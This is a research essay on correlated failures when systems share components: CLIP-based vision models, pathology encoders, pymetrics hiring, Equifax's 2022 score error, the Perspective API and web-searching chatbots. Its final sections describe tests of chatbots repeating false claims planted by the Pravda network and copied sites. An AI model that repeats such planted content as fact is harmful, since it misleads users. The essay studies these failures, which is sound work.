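The collision argument predicts scores below chance. A model that can't tell two pictures apart gives the same answer for both, so it gets one right and one wrong and receives no credit for the pair. The original version of LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, got 5.5% of pairs right. However, a model whose answers don't depend on the picture would do just as badly, so a low score doesn't show where the information was lost.

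The researchers also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and compared CLIP's accuracy on each pattern with that of the vision-language models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP. They concluded that these models inherit CLIP's weaknesses.

The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. With only nine patterns, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Google's closed models Bard and Gemini had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, about as high as those of the two models known to use CLIP, while GPT-4V's was 0.31. Bard and Gemini may have used similar encoders, or some patterns may be hard for every model, in which case the correlations would be high even if the models inherited no errors from CLIP.

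Across ten versions of the same type of encoder, more data and more parameters helped with only two of the nine patterns, which were color and the state or condition of objects.

### Adding a second encoder

Two encoders together lose a distinction only if both lose it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports experiments that gave LLaVA both CLIP and DINOv2. In one version, the researchers added the two embeddings in different proportions. In another, they interleaved them so that the language model received both.

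| Visual input to LLaVA | Image pairs right | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Sum, 50% DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| Sum, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| Both, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Adding the embeddings improved the answers about pictures but made the model worse at following instructions. Interleaving avoided that trade-off but doubled the visual input the language model had to process. The gain was smaller for LLaVA-1.5, whose score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% of pairs at the same image resolution. Its score for reading text in pictures fell from 61.3 to 58.7.

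The test also favors adding DINOv2, because the researchers chose only pairs of pictures that DINOv2 separates. Adding it would presumably help much less on pictures that it also fails to separate.

### The same encoder can give very different results

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with vision-language models that use the same image encoder, left unchanged while the rest of each model was trained. In one test, the models had to choose the caption that fit a picture, for example by telling whether an object was to the left or right of another. CLIP was right on 49.0% of the pictures, about the same as guessing, and LLaVA-1.5 was right on 96.6%, so the encoder must have captured the information that CLIP failed to use.

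The encoder that CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 share produces a summary embedding of the whole picture and 576 further embeddings, one for each small patch. CLIP compares captions with the summary only, while LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch embeddings. Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone, and its accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 84.5% for a version they trained in a similar way on the patch embeddings. The system that received only the summary therefore lacked information that the patch embeddings still held.

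*Eyes Wide Shut?* measured the similarity of summary embeddings but tested models that receive patch embeddings, which undermines part of its reasoning. Li and colleagues used the same image pairs with a different scoring method and found that LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% right and CLIP got 14.0%. They also raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 6 points, without changing the encoder, by generating answers in a way that gives more weight to the image. Interleaving features from a second encoder had improved the score by about as much.

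Two products that use the same encoder can differ in which inputs they confuse. For example, a photo search that stores one summary embedding per picture will confuse left and right in some cases where a chatbot that receives a separate embedding for each image patch does not.

### When the information is there but the model doesn't use it

Vision-language models can do worse than their own encoders. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The readout did much better, and the full models often dropped to near chance, although the visual information remained accessible throughout the model. Retraining the language model alone helped more than retraining any other single part, which suggests the main fault was there.

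Orientation is one of the nine patterns on which CLIP did badly. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated pictures and objects in small steps and trained a linear formula to recover the angle from the embeddings. The formula's average error was below 3 degrees for every encoder they tested, including CLIP. But when they asked one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision, how far a picture of a dog had been rotated, it answered "90 degrees" for 149 of the 180 rotations.

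That result is weaker evidence against the encoder hypothesis than it first appears. The researchers fitted a separate formula to each set of pictures and tested it on other rotations of the same pictures, which is far easier than reading the angle of an unfamiliar object. For pictures with an object pasted onto a background, the estimates became nearly random when the background was rotated too. The information is in the embedding, but perhaps not in a form that a general-purpose model can easily learn to use.

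*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each kind of fault occurs. The researchers asked two models about the color, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. When a model was wrong, they used a small classifier to check whether the model's internal representation of the picture contained evidence for the right answer. The classifier found such evidence in 84.4% of the errors by a version of LLaVA and 70.0% of those by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. After allowing for the classifier's mistakes, the researchers estimated that the shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

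Making the models give more weight to the part of the picture that showed the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found the evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference supports the diagnosis, although most errors remained in both groups. Color, material and shape may also be unusually easy for the encoder, since color was one of the few patterns on which larger encoders had improved.

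Encoders are partly at fault. In *GenHancer*, Ma and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP to capture finer detail, which raised its score on a test of the nine visual patterns by 6 percentage points. Vision-language models that used the improved encoder also did better on visual tasks. But in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the image features in three models built on CLIP and found that the language model could largely make up for it. An encoder's weakness thus partly limits downstream systems, but it doesn't pass through to them unchanged.

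A shared encoder can cause most joint failures even if it causes a minority of each system's errors. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that missing evidence explains at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors. Suppose that, in the earlier example of five systems that are each wrong on 10% of cases, the shared component caused 22.5% of each system's errors instead of half. All five would still fail together on about 2.25% of cases, more than 2,000 times as often as independent systems would.

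That calculation assumes that the systems' other errors are independent, which may be too optimistic. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested six models, not all with the same encoder, on 83 samples where altering the picture had barely affected the answers of one of them, Qwen3-VL. A simple classifier using each model's own encoder could tell altered pictures from originals 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' answers rarely changed, so a different encoder would probably not fix such cases. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that many answers stayed the same however much they blurred the picture, and that benchmarks still gave credit for those answers.

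All of these studies needed access to a model's internals, so they mostly cover small open models. They provide little evidence about how much the leading commercial models depend on their encoders.

### Pathology encoders that record the hospital

An encoder can also fail by separating things that belong together. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue before examining them under a microscope, and laboratories use different stains, procedures and scanners. An encoder for these images should capture the disease without also capturing these differences. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten publicly available encoders on 2,000 image patches from five medical centers, covering five types of cancer.

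For each patch they found the 50 patches with the closest embeddings, then computed a robustness index over the whole dataset:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbors with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbors from the same medical center}}$$

An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the medical center does. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the medical center from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

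The center that supplied an image affected diagnoses in a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the most similar patches. De Jong and colleagues traced the neighbors that had led to each wrong label for breast and colon cancer, for which all five centers had supplied images. If the center made no difference, about 20% of these misleading neighbors would have come from the same center as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was more than 95% among the closest neighbors.

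Tools can avoid errors from this flaw, unlike errors from a collision, because the embedding still contains information about the disease. A more complex tool could learn to discount the medical center if its training data included enough centers for each disease. But if one hospital supplied most of the examples of a rare cancer, several tools trained on the same embeddings could all learn to treat that hospital's stain as a sign of the cancer. The study did not compare several tools' errors case by case, so it doesn't show how often they would misclassify the same patient. Changing the encoder would probably reduce the problem but not remove it, since all ten encoders recorded the medical center to a substantial degree.

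## What happens to people who are judged many times through the same score?

An error in a derived score affects the same person's application to every decision-maker that buys the score, whereas an error in an image encoder affects certain pictures. Suppose a woman applies for a car loan, an apartment and a credit card in the same month, and the bank, the landlord and the card company all order the same score. She has had one assessment instead of three, even though the three never communicate and each thinks it is making its own decision. Applying to a fourth company that uses the score won't get her a new assessment.

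If two employers hire the same vendor to screen applicants and use the same model, each applicant gets the same score at both. If the employers also use the same cutoff, they will reject the same applicants. Decision-makers can also share only part of a score.

If the employers use different models but the vendor feeds both models the same measurements of the applicant, the numbers can differ. Suppose each model is a weighted sum, so that employer $j$ gives an applicant with measurements $x$ the score $s_j = w_j \cdot x$. An error $\delta$ in the measurements then changes the score by

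$$\Delta s_j = w_j \cdot \delta$$

If a bad internet connection makes an applicant's reactions look slow, she loses points with every employer whose model gives higher scores for speed, but not with employers whose models don't measure it.

If the vendor assesses the applicant again for each employer, a one-off problem such as a bad connection no longer carries over from one employer to the next. But the employers still share the vendor's methods, such as its choice of tests and how it trains models. A test that measures planning ability badly will do so every time the applicant takes it.

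### Four million applications through one vendor

All these kinds of sharing occur at pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues followed 3,372,132 people who submitted 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings. Most earlier studies of hiring algorithms covered a single employer, so they could not follow applicants from one employer to the next.

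An applicant assessed by Pymetrics plays 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are common to all positions. Pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another position within 330 days, so playing badly once can affect later applications.

pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people who already do the job at the client company from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications do not earn a recommendation.

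Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so hiring managers probably didn't read many that the model had not recommended. But the data do not include the employers' final decisions, and some employers may have looked further down the list.

The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, and 42 of these models served more than one employer. But very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most of the findings concern different models from the same vendor. Because the researchers do not separate applications made within 330 days of each other from those further apart, they can't tell how much of the overlap comes from the stored gameplay and how much from the vendor's methods.

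### How many applicants failed everywhere

The researchers compared the all-fail rate with the rate that independent decisions would give. If position $j$ rejects a share $r_j$ of its applicants, and applicant $i$ applied to the set of positions $A_i$, the baseline for $N$ applicants is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j \in A_i} r_j$$

For someone who applied to three firms, the baseline is how often three applicants, one picked at random at each firm, would all fail.

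Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position rejected exactly 41.8% of applicants and decided independently, those shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because the researchers' baseline uses each position's own rejection rate. The observed share of people with no recommendation was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

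The 4% figure represents about 21 people, since only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 applicants. About 84% of the people in the data applied only once, so they are not part of this comparison.

Someone might also fail everywhere because she keeps applying for jobs that don't suit her. To see whether other positions would have helped, the researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 applicants. None of them failed all 495 models, and the applicant with the fewest recommendations got 52.

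Few people would apply for 495 jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a narrower search. For each applicant, they took the models that had actually assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with any of those models. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. When they drew models at random from each person's list, it took 25 models to bring the all-fail rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

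The figure of 25 depends on very few people, because 0.1% of 939 applicants is about one person. The last cases disappear slowly. If the applicant with 52 recommendations applied to 25 positions whose models were chosen at random from the 495, she would still have about a 6% chance of failing at every one. Passing would only send her application to a human recruiter.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, recommends applying across different roles and industries. She says in an interview in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that applying again through an identical screening process does not produce a new evaluation.

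### Would separate employers have rejected the same people?

The shared vendor is not necessarily the cause of an all-fail rate above the baseline. Some applicants may be weaker candidates for most jobs, just as some test questions are hard for most models, so even employers with nothing in common would reject them more often. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicant quality.

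For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers and recorded which ones led to contact from the employer. Bommasani and colleagues used these data for comparison. They grouped the résumés into "applicants", treating two résumés as the same person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and a few other details, and then calculated how many applicants heard from no employer.

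| Applications per applicant | Number of applicants | Independence baseline | Heard from no employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Over the whole dataset, the observed rates did not differ significantly from the baseline. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single provider.

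Bommasani and colleagues describe the experiment's design but do not discuss a weakness it creates in the comparison. The résumés varied in details such as names and club memberships but were otherwise about equally appealing. If no applicant is much weaker than another, hardly anyone can be turned down by every employer. This would be true even if all 108 employers had used the same screening model, unless one of the varied details strongly affected that model's decisions.

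On average, employers did not react strongly to these applicant characteristics. The largest effect that Kline and his coauthors stress is that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports that an associate degree or membership of a political or academic club made no significant difference. If two equally sized groups differed by 2.1 points in their chance of contact, the share of applicants who fail all ten applications would rise from about 6.4% to 6.5%, a change too small to detect among 124 applicants.

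Applicants differ, and those differences could produce the pymetrics figures without any shared component. Suppose 15% of applicants have an 87.5% chance of rejection at any position, the other 85% have a 34% chance, and the employers decide independently. The average rejection rate is then 42%, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere is about 10% after four applications and 4% after ten, which is what the pymetrics data show. The example is invented, and people who apply to ten positions may differ from those who apply to four, but it shows that these rates alone can't identify the cause.

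Part of the contrast between the two datasets may thus come from real differences among the pymetrics applicants. If the 15% would do badly in most of the jobs, employers that judged them separately would reject many of them anyway. But if they are only bad at the games, the shared games are the cause of their rejections. To find out which is true, researchers would need to know how the same people fared with employers that screen in some other way. Hedden and Raghavan argue that even a different set of rejections would not necessarily leave fewer people out of work.

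### Racial disparities that the averages hid

Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it, and applicants don't enter their name or race when they play the games. The company's own researchers pooled recommendations across positions and found no disparity large enough to concern US regulators.

Under the four-fifths rule, the usual threshold, a selection process has *adverse impact* on a group if it selects members of that group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues also found no adverse impact when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

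Analyzing each position separately, as is done under US guidelines, changed the results. Among positions with enough data, the models had adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of 772 and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883, after a correction for testing many positions. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and those 47 received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

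Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of the white applicants for both. Each group's overall rate is 50%, but the rate for Black applicants in finance is only 0.6 times the rate for white applicants.

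In the actual data, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so reversals as large as this were probably not the main reason. Pooling also dilutes large gaps at some positions with small gaps at many others, which seems to fit the data better.

The disparities might come from the shared games. Bana guesses that some gameplay acts as a proxy for race, though she says there is no causal evidence for this. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and people who have lived in poverty may treat risk differently from people who have always been financially comfortable. Any model that rewards risk-taking would then pass the disadvantage on. But each model also learns from the client's current staff, so some disparities may come from the client's past hiring. Separating these explanations would require comparing the weights different models give to the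 same games.

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation under US law, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

### The wrong credit scores of 2022

The pymetrics study found joint failures with no known error behind them. Equifax's faulty code in 2022 was a known error, but nobody has counted its joint effects. Having its own formula did not protect a lender that bought the faulty data. *Credit Scoring and the Equifax Coding Issue* (Equifax, 2022) confirms that the company sent updated data to lenders that computed their own scores. The error also led insurers to charge more for some policies, according to the New York attorney general's announcement in Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James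 Secures $725,000 From Equifax*.

The people affected had almost no way to notice the error. Equifax said that the information in their credit reports was correct, so someone who checked their report after a refusal would have found nothing wrong. Americans have a legal right to dispute errors in their files, and Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). But that procedure corrects records, and this error was in the calculation of the scores.

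According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), Equifax started investigating on 22 March, five days after the faulty code went live, and didn't produce a partial fix until 6 April. Equifax estimated that the error lowered the scores of about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania who were seeking credit. That estimate excludes an unknown number of people whose scores companies had checked through "soft" inquiries, which don't appear on a credit report.

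Correcting the code did not reverse the decisions lenders had already made. Equifax sent them updated scores. The Pennsylvania settlement also required it to keep reimbursing lenders that compensated their customers, for requests made through the end of 2024. Equifax denied wrongdoing.

A second coding error from the same month took much longer to clean up. The CFPB found that it had duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 consumer files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April 2022, but this did not remove the duplicates already stored, and Equifax did not finish deleting them until at least November.

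It is uncertain how much harm the wrong scores did. Equifax said in August 2022 that, by its initial analysis, only a small number of the people whose scores had shifted may have received a different credit decision. It added that lenders sometimes use scores from more than one source and may consider other factors, such as savings and employment. Equifax had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but a low figure is plausible for lenders that had other information. None of the official documents gives the number of people whom several lenders turned down because of the same wrong score.

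### Perspective, a score for other people's words

Perspective is a free service that rates how "toxic" text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

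A person who writes on several of these sites may be judged by the same score on each. Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and posts by LGBTQ people. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. Any site that relied on Perspective alone would therefore miss abuse later in a long comment. But sites could choose their own cutoffs and employ human moderators, and the survey does not measure how often several sites removed comments by the same person.

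Researchers also depended on the score. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to measure online discussion in 50 of them, to evaluate language models in 61, and to filter text out of training data in 29. Using the same score to filter and to evaluate can conceal its errors. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, developers remove that dialect from the training data, and a model that avoids the dialect then gets a good toxicity score.

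Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts in February 2023. The number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published data to 11,676, although the text was identical.

They then rescored text that 37 language models had written for Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank, including some whose scores had not changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The problem was that the leaderboard compared models scored by different versions of Perspective as if one version had scored them all, though the newer scores may well have been more accurate.

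Perspective is also about to fail in the other way, by shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to check an old result by running the text through Perspective again. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these for comparison, but not to score new text.

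They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools, so the long list of criticisms does not show that it is worse than tools nobody can inspect. Switching tools may not end the shared dependence on Jigsaw. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. A site that switches to it is no longer affected by Jigsaw's shutdown or unannounced updates, but it keeps Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and probably some of the same mistakes.

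## What happens when many systems retrieve from the same documents?

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers depends on pages that its developer did not write and that other chatbots can also find. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a language model answer questions about events after its training. But it also lets one false page affect many products at once, without anyone tampering with their models.

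### From question to answer

The system turns the user's question into a search query. It sends the query to an index, a searchable store of documents that a search provider has collected in advance. The index returns the passages that match best, and the language model writes an answer from them, usually with links.

Many indexes use an encoder to match queries to passages. The encoder gives the query $q$ and every passage $p$ an embedding, and the index returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity, $\cos(e(q), e(p))$. This similarity reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true, so a false passage on the right subject can rank as high as a true one.

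Two systems can share the documents, the index or the encoder. If they share documents, a false page can mislead both of them even when they use different search engines. If they share an index, neither will find a page missing from it. If they share an encoder, both may rank the same unsuitable passage first, such as instructions for canceling an order when the user asked how to keep it.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these the systems share. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots from four companies on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories published the same day. The best chatbot got 95.6% right. All six did worst on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. For example, a Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant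 sailors at 7%, but models answered from English-language pages that put it at 10% to 12%.

All four companies' chatbots made similar wrong substitutions, and the researchers infer that the companies share a bottleneck in multilingual search. That is possible, but separate search engines could also have returned the same English pages. The test may also have contributed, because its wrong options included near misses that any system could choose if it had not found the article.

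### Why models repeat the same false passage

Current models rarely misread what they find. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. The search had found nothing useful in 38.8% of the errors, and a source on the right topic but with different details in 32.7%. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. But every model that accurately reads a false passage and relies on it will give a false answer. Better reading therefore doesn't protect against a false source, and may make the models' errors more alike.

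A second passage that contradicts the false one can prevent the error, if the search returns it and the model detects the conflict. A model may also reject a false passage because of what it learned in training. This protection is weakest for recent events, which are a main reason to use retrieval. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Relying on prior knowledge can also cause errors, and 8.2% of the chatbots' errors came from overriding the evidence they had retrieved.

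Developers can also check sources, for example by blocking or labeling unreliable sites. These checks can fail when another site copies the text. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes an English article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. ChatGPT cited the repost when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German. A filter that blocked only RT's own site would have missed the repost.

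### Giving models the same false input

To test how much a shared error matters, Zinner (2026) compared models that all received the same false evidence with models that each received different false evidence. The tasks, the amount of error and the scoring stayed the same. The study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, is a working paper from the website Future Shock. In an earlier panel of nine AI services, sharing the false evidence modestly increased joint failure, though the supporting data were weak. In a newer panel of six, the results were too imprecise to show whether sharing made any difference.

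The same paper compares two ways to make failures less alike: giving the models different sources, or replacing one of the AI services with another. Zinner had predicted that different sources would help more, but replacing the service helped more in both tests. The replacement changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show that the model itself made the difference. It still suggests that separate sources are not always the best protection.

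A follow-up in September 2026, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, shows that sharing an input can change how often systems fail together while barely changing their average failure rate. Zinner gave eight AI services 1,677 artificial tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems and extracting information from records, with errors planted in them. In one condition, all eight services received the same corrupted version of a task. In the other, each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. A service succeeded only if it corrected the error in exactly the required form.

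| | Separately drawn errors | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| All-fail rate | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The number of tasks on which all eight failed rose from 77 to 117. The change in the average was small enough to be due to chance.

The study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation. The analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan, and before collecting the data Zinner skipped a required check that the study would have failed. The comparison in the table also came after the planned analysis. Other measures showed less of an effect. The share of tasks on which at least four services failed fell slightly, from 69.65% to 68.99%, and the evidence that wrong final answers became more concentrated was inconclusive.

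Sharing the error also explains only part of the joint failure. If the eight services had failed independently at an average rate of 59.23%, they would all have failed on at most about 1.5% of the tasks. All eight failed together three times as often as that even when their errors were drawn separately, probably because some tasks were harder than others and separate draws sometimes produced the same error.

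### How concentrated the cited sources are

Studies of AI search often measure concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. If a system gives $T$ citations to $U$ different sites, and $n_i$ of them go to site $i$, the index adds up the differences between every pair of sites and divides the sum by $UT$:

$$G = \frac{1}{UT}\sum_{i<j}\lvert n_i - n_j\rvert$$

It is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site gets nearly all of them. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) applied it to news sites, which received 9% of about 366,000 citations from real conversations in spring 2025. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers cited sites of all kinds. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covers searches in four commercial areas, including consumer electronics and real estate, between January and March 2026.

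| Gini index | Yang | *Synthetic Sources?* | *Don't Measure Once* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 0.648 | 0.684 |
| Google (Gemini in the 2026 studies) | 0.69 | 0.595 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 0.563 | 0.671 |

All of these values indicate substantial concentration, but the ranking of the companies varies by study. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports the highest value, 0.895 for Baidu's AI answers in Chinese, compared with 0.500 for Google's in Chinese and 0.462 in English. A single site received 27.1% of Baidu's citations.

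The Gini index can rise when a system becomes less dependent on its main sources. Suppose a system cites ten sites ten times each, which gives an index of 0. If it then also cites 90 other sites once each, the index rises to 0.43, although the ten main sites now get only 53% of the citations instead of all of them. Similarly, in Yang's data, Perplexity had a higher index than Google, but its 20 most-cited news sites received a smaller share of its news citations (28.5%, against 31.9% for Google). OpenAI's 20 most-cited news sites received 67.3% of its news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%.

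Two chatbots can each draw heavily on a single site and still share no sources, because the sites may be different. Yang compared how the companies' models distributed their news citations, using a scale on which 1 means identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Suzgun and colleagues also found large differences between chatbots. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site both overall and for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions.

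A heavily cited site isn't necessarily a single point of failure, because other sites may carry the same facts. Anthropic's Claude never cited the BBC in that study and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. A rarely cited site can still mislead every chatbot on a question that no other site covers. Measuring this risk would require checking, for each question, whether different systems drew on the same document or on copies of it. The Gini index can't show this because it combines citations across many questions.

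Different sites may also be less independent than they look. *Synthetic Sources?* lists sites with cited pages that appear to be written by AI. These pages include all 62 checked from one site and 61 of the 520 checked from Reddit. If a model's mistake ends up on such a page, other systems can retrieve it and treat it as independent evidence.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected contamination is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network's real audience was AI. The articles could reach chatbots through their training data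 or through search results.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Testers asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. When asked why Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that he had.

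These results show that several chatbots can make the same false statement, but NewsGuard withheld the results for individual chatbots, so outsiders can't calculate how often all ten did. It is also unclear how many of the false answers came from the Pravda network. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network's false stories. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of the difference.

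In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues repeated part of the test on 22 April 2025 and reached a different conclusion. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. About 8% (34 answers) cited Pravda sites, and four of those used the sites to support a false claim.

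The researchers attribute the citations to *data voids*, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or the researchers' own, about details that hardly appeared outside the Pravda network. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. In the researchers' view, the chatbots cited Pravda because the search found little else, and most users would rarely ask such narrow questions.

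Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as false. The second criticism is partly right, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim "only with a caveat urging caution", but counted clear refutations as debunks. The difference between 33% and 5% therefore comes at least partly from the choice of questions and the scoring.

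The retest also has weaknesses. It used few questions, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The chatbots and the web may also have changed since NewsGuard's test. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda citations for the question about Truth Social. The companies may have fixed the problem, or NewsGuard's article may have given search engines the reliable page they lacked on the subject.

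Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both contribute to Pravda citations. A propagandist who invents an event creates a topic that reliable sources don't cover, so a search can find only the invented story. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also treats the two causes as overlapping. The finding that Pravda citations appear mainly on obscure questions fits both explanations, so it doesn't rule out manipulation.

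### Obscure questions and leading questions

Later studies also suggest that the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Maristany de las Casas tested four chatbots and found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a 2026 test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly challenged false claims from foreign states. AI summaries in search results did so less often, but still most of the time.

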